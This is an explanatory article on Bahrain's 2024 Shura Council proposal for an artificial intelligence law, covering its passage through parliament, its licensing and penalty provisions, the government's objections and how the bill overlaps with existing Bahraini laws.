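# Bahrain's Shura Council draft law on artificial intelligence

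## How the proposal was made, approved and sent to the elected chamber

Bahrain's draft law on artificial intelligence (AI) has 38 articles. It would require developers and sellers of AI systems to obtain licences, create a state unit to supervise them, and punish a range of misuses with fines or prison. Five members of the Shura Council, the upper chamber of parliament, which the King appoints, proposed it in early 2024. The Council approved the proposal on 28 April 2024 and sent it to the government for drafting as a bill. The bill then had to go through the elected chamber, the Shura Council again, and the King before it could become law. Several English-language accounts wrongly described the text as a law that Bahrain had already passed.

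### The two chambers and the path of a member's proposal

The two chambers form the National Assembly and have the same number of members. Voters elect the Council of Representatives, which Bahrain's English-language press often calls "Parliament", while the King appoints the Shura Council by royal order. According to the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Explanatory note for amendments of the Constitution of the Kingdom of Bahrain* (2024), an official commentary on constitutional changes of 2012, both chambers take part in legislation and members of either may propose a law. Only the elected chamber can reject a new government's programme or declare that it cannot work with the prime minister.

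What a member submits is a proposal. The government turns it into a bill, and Arabic parliamentary usage has a separate term for each: *iqtirah bi-qanun* for the proposal, *mashru' qanun* for the bill. Under the constitution and the Shura Council's internal regulations, which appear in English in the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Legislative Decree No. (55) of 2002* (2024), a proposal that starts in the Shura Council goes through these steps:

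1. Between one and five members sign the proposal and submit it to the Council's chairman. They attach a memorandum that names the constitutional provisions concerned and explains the proposal's principles and aims.
2. The chairman refers it to a committee, which may hear the sponsors. The committee advises the Council to take up the proposal, reject it or suspend consideration.
3. The Council votes. An absolute majority of the members present decides, and the chairman's side wins a tie. If the Council agrees to take up the proposal, it refers it to the government.
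4. The government has six months from the referral to draft a bill and send it to the Council of Representatives. It may attach observations of its own.
5. The Council of Representatives considers the bill first and the Shura Council second. In the Shura Council, members vote on the principle of the bill, then on each article, then on the whole.
6. Once both chambers have approved the same text, the speaker of the Council of Representatives sends it to the prime minister, who submits it to the King. The King ratifies and promulgates it, or returns it to the chambers with reasons.

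If the chambers disagree twice over a bill, Article 85 of the constitution requires the National Assembly to meet as one body, with the speaker of the elected chamber presiding. This seldom happens. In the annual session that ended in 2025, the Shura Council examined 38 draft laws, according to The Daily Tribune's *Shura reviews 49 laws in latest session*. Both chambers backed 30 of them, the Shura Council returned seven to the elected chamber, and one went to a joint meeting after the chambers twice failed to agree.

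Under the regulations, the committee in step 2 gives its opinion on "the idea" of the proposal, and the Shura Council then votes only on whether the idea should go forward. The Council has therefore not committed itself to the 38 articles. If the bill comes back from the Council of Representatives, Shura members can amend any article or reject the bill in principle.

The regulations also allow the chairman to ask a proposal's sponsors to correct or withdraw it before it reaches a committee if it conflicts with the constitution or repeats provisions of laws already in force. The AI proposal went on to committee, though the government later objected that existing laws already covered much of what it proposed.

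The six-month limit dates from 2012. Before then, the constitution required only that a proposal reach the Council of Representatives in the same annual session or the next one. The Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's commentary treats the limit as a rule of good order, so a law is still valid if the government misses it. According to the commentary, the government's observations are meant to put its views before both chambers while they debate. The government must therefore still draft a proposal it dislikes, but it can send its objections with the draft.

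Members' proposals normally lapse at the end of a legislative term, and a proposal also falls if all of its signatories leave the chamber. Neither rule applied to the AI proposal once the Shura Council had approved it and referred it to the government.

### The sponsors and the committee

The proposal had five sponsors, the most that the regulations allow. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain lawmakers urge caution in digital playground*, published when they submitted the text, named them as Ali Al Shehabi, Jamal Fakhro, Jihad Al Fadhel, Mohammed Ali Hassan and Dalal Al Zayed. Al Shehabi, vice-chairman of the Council's human rights committee, led the group. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain, Algeria seek Arab AI regulation deal* identifies Fakhro as the Council's first deputy chairman. Al Zayed chaired the legislative and legal affairs committee.

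The newspaper's report on the submission is undated, but the sponsors must have submitted the draft by 1 March 2024. Jain (2024), in *Bahrain*, a notice for the legal news service Lexis Middle East, summarised a press report of that date that the Council would take up the draft at its next session, after which it would go to committee.

The proposal went to the legislative and legal affairs committee, which was chaired by one of the proposal's five authors. *Individuals exploiting AI technologies may face imprisonment and fines* (Mariya, 2024) reports that the committee consulted officials responsible for health, education, justice and Islamic affairs, the interior, trade and industry, transport and telecommunications, information, cabinet business, and the government's relations with parliament. The committee also sought comments from the National Space Science Agency, Bahrain Polytechnic,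 the Information and eGovernment Authority, the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority and Tamkeen, the state labour fund. Al Zayed described the review as complex and challenging, and said the law would be a pioneering step in the region.

All of this took about eight weeks, which is quick for a text that affects so many departments. Mariya names the bodies but not what they advised, and Council committees meet in private. The fact that these bodies took part is poor evidence that they agreed, since most of them belong to the same government that told the elected chamber some months later that the bill needed adjustment and overlapped with existing law.

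### The vote of 28 April 2024

The committee recommended approval, and the Council approved the proposal on Sunday 28 April 2024. That date is inferred from the Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Shura Council approves law to curb AI abuse*, which placed the vote "yesterday", and Lexis Middle East's *Bahrain* (2024), which dates that article 29 April. The Daily Tribune seems to have mistakenly attributed the committee's report to the five sponsors who submitted the proposal.

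Accounts differ on whether the vote was unanimous. Gulf Daily News, another English-language Bahraini newspaper, reported the day after the vote that it was. On 30 April, Mariya reported the same. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a register of AI initiatives in national parliaments, also says the vote was unanimous. The Daily Tribune reported that every member except Bassam Albinmohamed approved the proposal.

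The Daily Tribune's report that one member dissented is more credible than the reports of a unanimous vote. It names the dissenter, Albinmohamed, and quotes his speech, in which he accepted the proposal's basic intent but had reservations about carrying it out, and argued that a country of Bahrain's size should act together with the other Gulf states. A reporter is unlikely to have invented that, but could easily write "unanimously" when only one member dissented. More than one source describes the vote as unanimous, but this adds little support because Mariya's account and the one in Gulf Daily News are probably not independent. They are closely similar, and both forecast that the bill would reach Parliament within six months. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's entry deserves more weight because the organisation gets its information from parliaments, but the entry is a summary of only a few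 lines.

Both versions could be defensible, because the regulations count a member who abstains as neither a supporter nor an opponent. If Albinmohamed spoke against the proposal and then abstained, nobody voted against it. The Council's official minutes would settle the point, since they must record each member's vote by name. The regulations require the minutes to be published in a supplement to the Official Gazette. Based on the press reports, the safest description is that the Council approved the proposal with one dissent. The dissent did not affect the result, because approval needed only a majority of the members present.

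### To the government, and then to the Council of Representatives

The proposal next went to the government. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Takes Steps Towards AI Regulation with New Proposed Law* reported in English on Al Shehabi's interview with the newspaper Alayam about the text, which the Shura Council had approved and which was "now being sent to the executive branch". The article is undated, but it must have been published after 28 April 2024 and before the bill reached the elected chamber. If the referral followed soon after the vote, the government's six months ran out around the end of October 2024.

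The first clear sign of the bill in the Council of Representatives is a letter from the government to that chamber about a draft law of 38 articles that the Shura Council had introduced. Darwish reported the letter in *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives*, which is also undated. However, The Daily Tribune's website appears to number its articles in order of publication. The number of Darwish's article falls between those of *Shura Council embraces artificial intelligence for new era of efficiency in lawmaking*, which concerns the opening of the Council's annual session in October 2024, and an article on an internet governance forum that ran from 16 to 18 December 2024.

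That puts the report of the letter between October and the second half of December 2024, though the bill may have arrived a little earlier. The government therefore either met its six-month constitutional deadline or missed it by a few weeks. Finding a more exact date would require the records of the Council of Representatives. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's register confirms that the bill arrived, since it lists the text as under review in that chamber.

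| Step | Date | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors submit the proposal | By 1 March 2024 | Firm to within days |
| Shura Council approves it | 28 April 2024 | Firm |
| Council refers it to the government | After 28 April 2024 | Exact date unknown |
| Bill reaches the Council of Representatives | By about December 2024 | Inferred from article numbers |

### Reports that Bahrain had enacted the law

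The most prominent of the mistaken reports is *FALQs*, a survey of AI rules in the Gulf that the Law Library of Congress published in December 2024. In it, Al-Khalifa wrote that Bahrain had moved towards regulating AI "by enacting the region's first comprehensive AI law", but the next paragraph describes a bill on its way to the government for formal drafting and then to parliament. The second description matches the procedure, because a text that still awaits drafting has not passed either chamber as a bill, and the King has not ratified it. Al-Khalifa's summary of individual articles remains useful as an account of what the Shura Council approved in April 2024, but not of rules in force.

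Others made a milder form of the same error. Mariya opened with the approval of "a new law" and described the penalties people "may face" under it before explaining that the government had yet to draft the legislation. The Inter-Parliamentary Union writes that "this law mandates" certain rules, then adds that the Council of Representatives is still reviewing it. Newspaper headlines probably started the confusion, since "Shura Council approves law" is a natural shorthand in English. In Bahrain, the Shura Council's approval of a proposal by its own members comes near the beginning of the process, but a foreign reader could easily take it for the end because the upper chamber votes last in many countries.

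Law firms writing for clients were more careful. Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws* (2024), a guide with a review date of 31 December 2024, described the Shura Council as having approved "a proposal on a draft". Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) advises company directors that Bahrain has no single law specific to AI, so their liability arises under existing legislation. Al Zayed, one of the sponsors, also still called the text a bill (*mashru' qanun*) when discussing its penalties in July 2026 in *الزايد لـ “البلاد”: سحب الترخيص أبرز عقوبات إساءة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an article in the Bahraini daily Al-Bilad.

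## What the bill would require, forbid and punish

The 38 articles fall into seven chapters. Al-Khalifa gives article numbers for 19, and newspaper reports describe some of the others without numbers. These accounts describe the proposal of early 2024. The bill the government drafted from it may differ in wording or in the size of the fines.

### Conditions on all AI, and rules for each sector

The law would cover the programming, processing and development of AI within Bahrain's jurisdiction. According to The Daily Tribune's report on the submission, AI would have to respect constitutional rights and freedoms, the principles of Islam, national unity, and public order and morality. It would be barred from inciting people, promoting sectarianism, or harming public health or the environment. Systems would have to be accurate, secure and upgradable, and serve peaceful purposes. They would also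 have to comply with Bahraini law and with international agreements on AI, with some exception for classified material.

A regulator would find it much harder to judge whether software respects national unity than whether it has security measures, and the press accounts give no test for respecting national unity. This matters because some of the broad conditions carry penalties. Mariya reports a fine of up to BD2,000 (Bahraini dinars, about US$5,300) for programming or processing AI systems in a way that infringes social values or traditions.

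Al-Khalifa lists uses of AI in medicine (surgery, radiology, early prediction of disease, examination, diagnosis and treatment), education, engineering, tourism, sport, the media, the courts and science. Article 8 leaves detailed rules to individual ministers, each of whom would have to regulate AI in their own sector. The bill itself therefore seems to contain no standard for, say, software that analyses X-rays. A hospital would follow the health minister's rules on using the software, while the company that developed it would need a licence from the AI Unit.

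*Bahrain Pioneers AI Regulation with New Standalone Law* (2024), a blog post by the technology company HyScaler from the day after the vote, reports that the responsible minister would have six months from the law's issue to publish by-laws. These would classify programs, processors and high-risk systems. The post closely matches Mariya's article, and both probably retell the same newspaper report, but Mariya does not mention the by-laws. If HyScaler is right, developers would not learn which systems count as high-risk until after the law had passed.

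The Cabinet would also have to write a national AI strategy to promote technology transfer, local skills and research, according to the Kingdom of Bahrain's *UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025), an assessment of how prepared the country is to use AI ethically. The report also lists provisions to protect intellectual property and encourage national talent. Its summary of the bill cites press articles from 2024, so it is weak evidence of what the bill contained when the report came out in November 2025.

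### Forbidden uses

Article 9 covers deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, but its wording reaches further. In Al-Khalifa's summary, it forbids:

1. uploading or "installing" personal images that damage someone's reputation or dignity;
2. manipulating or altering speeches, official statements or written communication;
3. modifying, editing or tampering with text, audio or images about individuals without their explicit consent.

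"Installing" an image is odd in English, and the Daily Tribune's report on the submission has "assemble" instead. Both words probably translate the Arabic *tarkib*, which can mean installing or assembling and is also commonly used for combining photographs into a fake one. On that reading, the first ban concerns fabricated images, but "uploading" leaves some doubt because it could also cover a genuine photograph that embarrasses someone.

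The third ban would also cover harmless edits, such as retouching a group photograph without the consent of the people shown. Neither account mentions an exception for satire or journalism. The Daily Tribune describes a ban on altering speeches and official statements without consent, whereas Al-Khalifa mentions consent only in the third ban. A press office that used AI to shorten a minister's speech with the minister's approval would be safe under the Daily Tribune's version but perhaps not under Al-Khalifa's.

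Article 12 forbids decisions about human life, personal freedom or bodily integrity that are based solely on AI. A court could not jail someone on a program's output alone, but a judge could apparently consult the program before deciding. Al-Khalifa gives no standard for how closely a human must examine the output, so it is unclear whether a doctor who approved every recommendation unread would comply.

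Al Shehabi, the lead sponsor, described this protection more broadly in an interview with Alayam. He presented it as a guarantee that AI would support human workers and not replace them, according to The Daily Tribune's report on the interview, *Bahrain's proposed law to ensure safe tech development and drive innovation*. Article 12 would not stop an employer from replacing clerks with software, because a clerk's work seldom involves decisions about life, liberty or the body. The penalties that Mariya lists may go further, since they include a fine for using AI to make decisions "requiring human intervention or assessment", but Mariya does not explain which decisions those are.

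The accounts also mention, without giving article numbers, bans on dangerous robots that nobody controls, AI that discriminates or invades privacy, and using a system for something other than its intended purpose. The most serious of the banned acts is deliberately using AI to incite unrest, sabotage or terrorism.

Al Shehabi also said that the law would provide for AI that protects children online, for example by filtering violent content and detecting bullying. Al-Khalifa's summary includes no such provision. In the same interview, Al Shehabi mentioned further legislation for children, so he may have been describing a plan rather than something in the bill.

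### The AI Unit and the licensing scheme

Article 15 creates the AI Unit, which would monitor compliance, set and enforce safety rules for AI systems, and penalise violations. Al Shehabi said it could investigate and gather evidence, and developers and users would have to report incidents and breaches to it. HyScaler says the Unit would belong to a ministry to be named later and would have "judicially authorized inspectors", which probably means officials with legal power to record offences. According to the Kingdom of Bahrain's assessment, the Unit would also coordinate AI matters across government.

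One body would therefore write rules, grant licences, investigate breaches and impose fines. Al-Khalifa says applicants could appeal if the Unit refused them a licence, but mentions no appeal against a fine or the loss of a licence. Other Bahraini law may provide one.

Under Articles 18 to 20, entities would need a licence from the AI Unit to program, process, develop or sell AI systems. Al-Khalifa gives no fee, licence duration, deadline for decisions or grounds for refusal, and does not name the body that would hear appeals.

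Using AI is not on the list, so an office worker would not need a licence to use a chatbot. At the other end, a company that builds and sells AI systems in Bahrain clearly would. The cases in between are harder:

- **A company that adapts a purchased model.** If it connects a chatbot to its own customer records, it may be "processing" an AI system. The government later objected, as Darwish reported, that the bill does not define "processor" clearly, and the published accounts bear this out. HyScaler lists processors alongside programs and systems, as if they were things, but under Article 21 a processor is someone who can owe compensation.
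- **A student or hobbyist.** Al-Khalifa writes that "entities" need licences, which suggests organisations. Mariya describes a fine for anyone who programs or develops AI without a licence. Neither mentions an exemption for research, education or private projects.
- **A foreign developer.** The government read the bill as applying only to entities based in Bahrain. If so, a foreign company could offer its model to Bahrainis without a licence, while a local competitor would need one.

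### Compensation for damage

Under Article 21, anyone who suffers damage from the programming, processing or development of AI may claim compensation from the programmer, processor or developer. According to the Daily Tribune's report on the vote, this right applies even if several people are responsible. Sellers need a licence but are not on Al-Khalifa's list of those who would have to pay. The summary also does not specify whether the victim must prove that the developer was at fault.

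Under a separate rule in Article 22, the owner of a robot or other electronically programmed machine would be liable for any damage it causes, unless the damage results from an external cause beyond the owner's control. Showing that they had been careful would not be enough for the owner to avoid liability.

This would change who pays under existing law, at least as Janahi (2024) interprets it in *The Legal Status of intelligent Robotics and the Liability of the Operator*. Janahi, who teaches civil law at the University of Bahrain, completed the study in 2021, before the proposal existed. She argues that Bahraini law treats even an intelligent robot as a thing that needs special care and holds its operator responsible. She defines the operator as the person or company that actually controls the robot and uses it for its own benefit or to serve customers. The law presumes the operator was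 at fault, so the victim does not have to prove negligence.

If a restaurant rented a delivery robot that injured a pedestrian, Article 22 would make the rental company liable as the robot's owner, whereas in Janahi's view the restaurant would be liable because it controls the robot. An owner may be easier to identify, but the restaurant is better placed to prevent the accident. The Kingdom of Bahrain's assessment describes the bill as holding "owners or operators accountable", which would cover both companies, but Al-Khalifa and The Daily Tribune mention only the owner in connection with robots.

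Janahi also recommended compulsory insurance for robot users and legal controls on robots before they enter circulation. The licensing scheme partly meets the second recommendation. Insurance does not appear in any of the accounts of the bill.

### Administrative and criminal penalties

The AI Unit would impose the administrative penalties, and the courts would impose the criminal ones. Bird & Bird's *GCC*, a law firm's guide to AI rules in the Gulf, notes that the bill would be the region's first AI-specific law with administrative fines. By comparison, Al-Khalifa describes the United Arab Emirates' AI ethics guidelines and charter as non-binding.

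The table compares figures from the submission with those from after the vote. Al-Khalifa cites Articles 23 to 29 for the sanctions without matching each offence to an article. A dash means the account does not mention the item.

| Measure or offence | The Daily Tribune, on submission | Mariya and Al-Khalifa, after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes | Yes, with a deadline to stop the violation |
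| Loss of licence | Yes | Yes |
| Daily fine, first violation | Up to BD100 | Up to BD100 |
| Daily fine, repeat within three years | BD200 | Up to BD200 |
| Cap on total administrative fines | BD10,000 | BD10,000 |
| Letting AI make decisions that need a human | Up to BD10,000 for "life-altering" decisions | Up to BD1,000 |
| Infringing privacy, personal freedom, social values or traditions | — | Up to BD2,000 |
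| Discrimination | BD1,000 to BD5,000 | Up to BD2,000 |
| Use for an unintended purpose | — | Up to BD2,000 |
| Uncontrolled or unauthorised robots | Up to BD10,000 | BD2,000 to BD5,000 |
| Developing AI without a licence | BD1,000 to BD5,000 | BD1,000 to BD10,000 |
| Faking official speeches; deception or manipulation | BD2,000 to BD20,000, and possibly prison | Up to three years in prison, BD5,000 to BD20,000, or both |
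| Inciting unrest, sabotage or terrorism | — | At least three years in prison |
| Attempted offence (Art. 31) | — | Up to half the maximum penalty |
| Confiscation (Arts. 32 and 33) | — | Devices, programs, tools or systems used in the offence |
| Company liability (Arts. 32 and 33) | — | Up to double the fine; closure or dissolution for repeat offences |

The AI Unit could fine an unlicensed developer up to BD100 a day, or up to BD200 a day for a repeat offender. At the maximum rates, the total would reach the BD10,000 cap after 100 days, or 50 days for a repeat offender. After that, further delay would bring no more administrative fines. A large company could treat BD10,000, about US$26,500, as a cost of doing business.

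The Unit might not be able to fine an unlicensed developer. The Daily Tribune's report on the vote describes the administrative penalties as applying to "licensed violators". Al Zayed used a similar phrase in Al-Bilad in July 2026, but it directly follows a mention of the withdrawal of licences and may refer only to that. Al-Khalifa and HyScaler describe the fines without limiting them to licence holders. If The Daily Tribune is right, the same calculation applies to a licensed developer who breaks the rules, and an unlicensed one would face only prosecution.

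The criminal penalties can be much heavier. Someone who uses AI to fake an official's speech would face up to three years in prison, a fine of BD5,000 to BD20,000 (about US$13,300 to US$53,200), or both. The maximum for a failed attempt would be 18 months and BD10,000. The court could also confiscate the equipment. If an employee made the fake on a company's behalf, the company could be fined up to BD40,000 in addition to the employee's penalty.

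By Mariya's figures, the maximum fine for faking a speech is 20 times the maximum for letting AI make a decision that needs a human. That ranking is strange if the second offence includes the life-and-death decisions covered by Article 12. The Daily Tribune's earlier figure of BD10,000 for such decisions would make more sense, and the two reports may describe different offences.

During the debate, Fatima Al Kooheji, who chairs the Council's committee on women and children, said the consequences for minors were unclear. According to HyScaler, she wanted a public awareness campaign before the law took effect, so that the law would not expose a large part of society to fines and jail. None of the accounts mentions lighter penalties for children, who could easily commit some of these offences with an ordinary phone app.

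### Conflicts between the reported figures

The Arabic text would settle the conflicts in the table, but none of these accounts quotes its penalty articles.

Sources disagree on whether three years in prison is the minimum or the maximum sentence. The day after the vote, Gulf Daily News reported that offenders would face "no less than three years in jail" or a fine of at most BD2,000. Al-Khalifa gives three years as the maximum. Mariya's account could explain both figures, since it gives a maximum of three years for deception and a minimum of three years for incitement and terrorism. Gulf Daily News probably applied the sentence for the gravest offence to the whole law. Al-Khalifa's summary omits the minimum, so the evidence for the incitement offence comes from Mariya and HyScaler, which are probably not independent of each other.

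The BD2,000 in the same sentence looks like a misprint for BD20,000, since a law would hardly offer so small a fine as the alternative to at least three years in prison. Other reports contain similar slips. After the vote, the Daily Tribune printed an impossible range of "BD5,000 to BD2,000", which Lexis Middle East repeated, and the headline of Mariya's article has "BD2,0000". Gulf Daily News may instead have taken the BD2,000 from one of the lesser offences.

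Reports differ on the maximum fine for unlicensed development. The Daily Tribune reported BD5,000 when the sponsors submitted the text, and Mariya reported BD10,000 after the vote. Several other fines also differ, and those for discrimination and for robots are lower in the later report. The legislative and legal affairs committee may have changed the fines between submission and the vote, or the two reporters may have condensed a long list of offences in different ways.

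No account mentions an amendment by the committee, and some evidence suggests there wasn't one. The daily fines and their cap are the same in both periods. Lexis Middle East's summary of a Gulf Daily News report of 1 March 2024 also gives the same "at least three years" and BD2,000 that the newspaper printed after the vote, though the newspaper may have reused its earlier wording. The committee was advising only on the idea of the proposal, so it had little reason to adjust individual fines. Mariya's figures are the better guide to what the Council approved because they were published after the vote and distinguish more offences. The committee's report should contain the text it recommended, which would show whether the amounts had changed.

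## The sponsors' case and the government's objections

Both the sponsors and the government wanted AI to be regulated. The sponsors wanted one law for the whole field and a body to enforce it. The government thought that existing laws already covered much of the field, and that officials should study and test the technology before parliament wrote detailed rules.

### What the sponsors hoped to achieve

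Al Shehabi made the fullest public case for the bill in his interview with Alayam. According to The Daily Tribune's account, he said that many countries had no adequate law on AI, and that countries that protected everyone involved, from programmers to end users, would lead in attracting AI companies and talent. He said the AI Unit would protect investors as well as the public. He expected AI to transform banking, logistics, transport, health care and government services in Bahrain, and wanted the country to act quickly.

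Clear rules can attract companies by reducing the risk that a regulator will later ban their products. The bill's unclear use of "processor" would weaken that effect. The Daily Tribune's report gives no example of a company that chose a country for its AI law. According to Al-Khalifa, Saudi Arabia, which also wants to lead in AI, has mostly issued principles and guidelines through a national data and AI authority.

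Al Shehabi also told the Council that Bahrain intended to use AI services across many sectors, and that criminals could use the same technology to forge voices, biometric data, official documents, audio and video, according to Mariya. In the interview, he also warned of harmful robots, which he said the AI Unit would prevent by monitoring developers. He wanted humans to keep making the decisive choices, and he told people who feared for their jobs that workers would have to keep improving their skills as AI changed their work.

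Al Zayed, whose committee reviewed the proposal, supported the law but called AI regulation "among the most formidable challenges for legislators" because the technology keeps changing and is open to outside influence. Another member, Jameela Al Salman, said the law came at a critical time because the race to regulate AI had already begun.

### Reservations in the Shura Council

Members who accepted the aim still had doubts about the text. Albinmohamed, the one dissenter, said lawmakers should consider whether Bahrain was a consumer or a producer of AI, The Daily Tribune reported. He called for joint Gulf action, arguing that so small a country might have little bargaining power with technology providers, and cited the European Union as a model.

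His question points to a weakness in the licensing scheme. If Bahrainis mostly use AI built abroad, licensing developers who work in Bahrain would cover few of the systems that affect them. A joint Gulf law would give foreign companies a stronger reason to comply, because they would risk losing a much larger market. So far the Gulf states have agreed on an ethics manual, which is weaker than a joint law. Bahrain adopted it in July 2025, according to the Information & eGovernment Authority's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025).

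Al Salman wanted penalties to reflect the stages that led to the harm and the sources the AI processed. For example, a developer who trained a medical program on faulty records might deserve a different penalty from a doctor who ignored its warnings. The reported fines leave courts some room to make such distinctions, but no account describes criteria for dividing blame between the developer and the doctor.

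Redha Faraj raised the issue of how data is collected and stored, and wanted humans to stay in control of health care, criminal justice and war. He also asked the Council to look into who owns the rights to inventions made with AI, and to find solutions for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The bill has provisions on intellectual property, but it is unclear from the published accounts how they would settle who owns such inventions. A Saudi draft law of 2023 would, according to Al-Khalifa, put AI-generated work in the public domain unless a person had clearly contributed to it.

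Al Kooheji raised a more immediate concern, asking what would happen to minors who broke the law and requesting an awareness campaign before it was enforced. Al Shehabi, by contrast, spoke of using AI to protect children.

### The government's letter

The government sent its objections to the Council of Representatives in writing. As Darwish reported them, they were:

- Four existing laws already cover many of the bill's aims, including data misuse, liability and digital safety. They are the Electronic Communications and Transactions Law of 2018, the Personal Data Protection Law of 2018, the Cybercrime Law of 2014 and the Civil Code of 2001. Parliament should refine these laws, because overlapping rules could cause confusion.
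- The word "processor" could mean a person, a machine or both. "User" is too narrow and leaves out imported devices and vehicles. Such wording would make the law hard to enforce, especially when an AI system makes a mistake.
- The bill would apply only to entities based in Bahrain, so AI activities run from abroad could escape regulation.
- The Cabinet would have to write a detailed AI strategy. It should set broad directions and leave the detail to specialised bodies.
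- AI regulation is at an early stage worldwide, and most countries rely on general policies. Bahrain should therefore try a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new technology under a regulator's supervision before the state fixes general rules.
- Officials need technical studies of AI's benefits and risks, particularly in data processing, decision-making and ethics. They should also examine its effects on security, individual rights and national interests.

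According to Darwish, the government asked for adjustments, not outright rejection. Parliament could meet several of the objections by amending the bill, for instance to improve its definitions, widen its scope and give the Cabinet less to do. The objections about overlap and timing are more serious because, if the government is right about them, much of the bill is unnecessary or premature.

### How far the four laws cover the harms

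The Electronic Communications and Transactions Law seems the least relevant of the four. According to the English text published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), it applies to electronic communications and transactions, and Baker McKenzie describes its purpose as keeping those transactions secure and intact. The law could matter if an AI system altered an electronic contract, but it would hardly matter if a robot injured someone.

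The Cybercrime Law covers more of the sponsors' concerns about forgery. Under Article 7 of the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Law No. (60) of 2014 on Information technology crimes* (2014), someone who alters a government body's data to pass off false information as true faces up to ten years in prison. Someone who falsifies other data also faces prison if doing so is likely to cause harm. Article 8 covers fraud by manipulating data, and Article 10 covers making pornography for online distribution, which would include pornographic deepfakes. Under Article 23, a crime defined in any other law carries its usual penalty when committed with a computer.

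Existing law applies less clearly to a fake video of a minister's speech. Someone who generates it at home has not altered any government data, so the ten-year penalty probably does not apply. A prosecutor could argue that the forger inserted false data that was likely to cause harm, but would be applying a forgery offence from 2014 to a new kind of act. The bill's ban on manipulating official speeches would remove that doubt, but it would not necessarily bring a heavier sentence, since the reported maximum is three years.

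The Personal Data Protection Law also covers some deepfakes. The Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Law No. (30) of 2018 with Respect to Personal Data Protection Law* (2018) defines personal data broadly enough to include a recognisable face, and counts altering data as processing. Under Article 4, processing generally needs the person's consent. This is close to the bill's ban on editing someone's image or voice without consent, but Article 58 does not make breaching Article 4 a crime in itself, so the victim would rely mainly on compensation and on orders from the data protection authority. The 2018 law also exempts journalism, art and literature from the consent rule if the data are accurate, while the accounts of the bill mention no such exception.

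Article 57, the government's main example of overlap, gives people compensation for damage from the processing of their personal data. It does not cover someone injured by a machine that used no personal data. The compensation comes from the data controller, who decides why and how to process the data. A "data processor" in that law is an outside contractor who handles data on the controller's behalf, and Article 57 does not mention processors. Article 21 of the AI bill does include the processor among those who must pay. A contractor could therefore be a "processor" under both laws but owe compensation under only one, which supports the government's warning about confusion.

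The two texts overlap less on decisions made by machines. Article 22 of the Personal Data Protection Law covers fully automated assessments of someone's work, finances, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. If a bank's software rates someone as a bad risk, that person can demand a free reconsideration that is not purely automated, except for some decisions about contracts. The AI bill would instead prohibit AI from making certain decisions alone, but only those about life, liberty or the body. The ban would cover a program that chose which patient received an organ, but Article 22 probably would not.

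The Civil Code is the broadest of the four. Article 158 in the Arabic text, the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *مرسوم بقانون رقم (19) لسنة 2001* (2001), requires anyone whose fault harms another person to pay compensation. Article 162 extends this to non-financial harm, including damage to honour and reputation, so the victim of a deepfake can already sue its maker. Article 160 already makes several wrongdoers jointly liable, which the sponsors presented as a feature of their bill. Article 170 answers part of Al Kooheji's question by requiring whoever must supervise a child, usually a parent, to pay for harm the child wrongfully causes, unless they prove that they supervised properly or that the harm would have happened anyway.

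The government was therefore largely right about compensation and partly right about forgery. Its case is weakest on decisions made by AI alone and on checking dangerous systems before they harm anyone. The bill's small fines give the government's case some further support. The data protection authority can already impose daily fines of up to BD1,000, or BD2,000 for a second violation within three years. The AI Unit's daily fines would be a tenth of those amounts, so they would add little deterrence in cases about personal data.

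### An imported driverless car

Suppose a Bahraini sends their foreign-made driverless car to collect a relative, and it injures a pedestrian on the way. Article 175 of the Civil Code makes whoever has custody of a dangerous thing pay for the damage it causes, and it lists cars and mechanical machines as dangerous. As in Janahi's account of robots, the pedestrian would not have to prove carelessness, and the owner would count as the operator. If a taxi company ran the car, it would probably have to pay.

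The custodian can avoid paying by proving an outside cause, such as an unforeseeable accident or the act of the victim or another person. An owner might blame the manufacturer's software. A court could reject this defence because the software is part of the car, but the article is unclear on this point. If the court accepted the defence, the pedestrian would have to sue the manufacturer under Article 158 and prove a fault in software written in another country.

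The bill would not solve this. Article 22 would make the owner liable but keep a defence for external causes, so the owner could blame the software again. Article 21 would give the pedestrian a claim against the developer, though not against a foreign one if the government read the bill's scope correctly. A better definition of "user" would not help with compensation either, because liability for the car depends on who owns it. The definition matters more for the duty of developers and users to report incidents. If it leaves out people who use imported vehicles, the AI Unit might never hear of the accident.

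The bill could make more difference before the accident. A dealer who sold the car in Bahrain would apparently need a licence to sell AI systems, which would give the AI Unit a chance to examine the car or the dealer. Someone who imported a car privately would avoid that check. The four laws include no such check, although traffic rules, which Darwish does not mention, may require inspections. Article 176 of the Civil Code lets a person threatened by a dangerous thing demand that its owner or custodian take precautions, but a pedestrian is unlikely to know about a software defect in time.

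Criminal law could also apply. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Updates Penal Code to Strengthen Accountability for Negligence* describes a 2025 decree that tightened the law on negligent death and injury. A prosecutor would still have to find a negligent person. An owner who ignored a safety recall might be considered negligent, but one who had maintained the car properly probably would not.

### A foreign service that processes Bahrainis' data

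The government contrasted the bill's narrow scope with the Personal Data Protection Law, which Darwish said applies to anyone using infrastructure in Bahrain. The comparison is fair, but the 2018 law also has limits. Article 2 applies it to people who live or have a place of business in Bahrain, and to others only if they process data "by using means situated in the Kingdom", which does not include merely sending data through Bahrain to somewhere else.

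| Situation | Personal Data Protection Law | The bill, as the government read it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company runs its chatbot on servers in Bahrain | Applies, and the company must appoint a local representative | Does not apply |
| A foreign company runs its chatbot entirely from abroad | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| A Bahraini bank sends customer records to a foreign AI company | Applies to the bank | Applies to the bank only if it counts as a "processor" or developer |

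The second row matters most, because a large AI company can serve Bahrain without an office or servers there. The law does not define "means", so a lawyer might argue that a customer's phone in Bahrain counts as one. If that argument failed, a Bahraini who typed medical details into the company's chatbot would have no claim against the company under Article 57. The government's warning about unregulated foreign AI therefore also applies to its preferred law.

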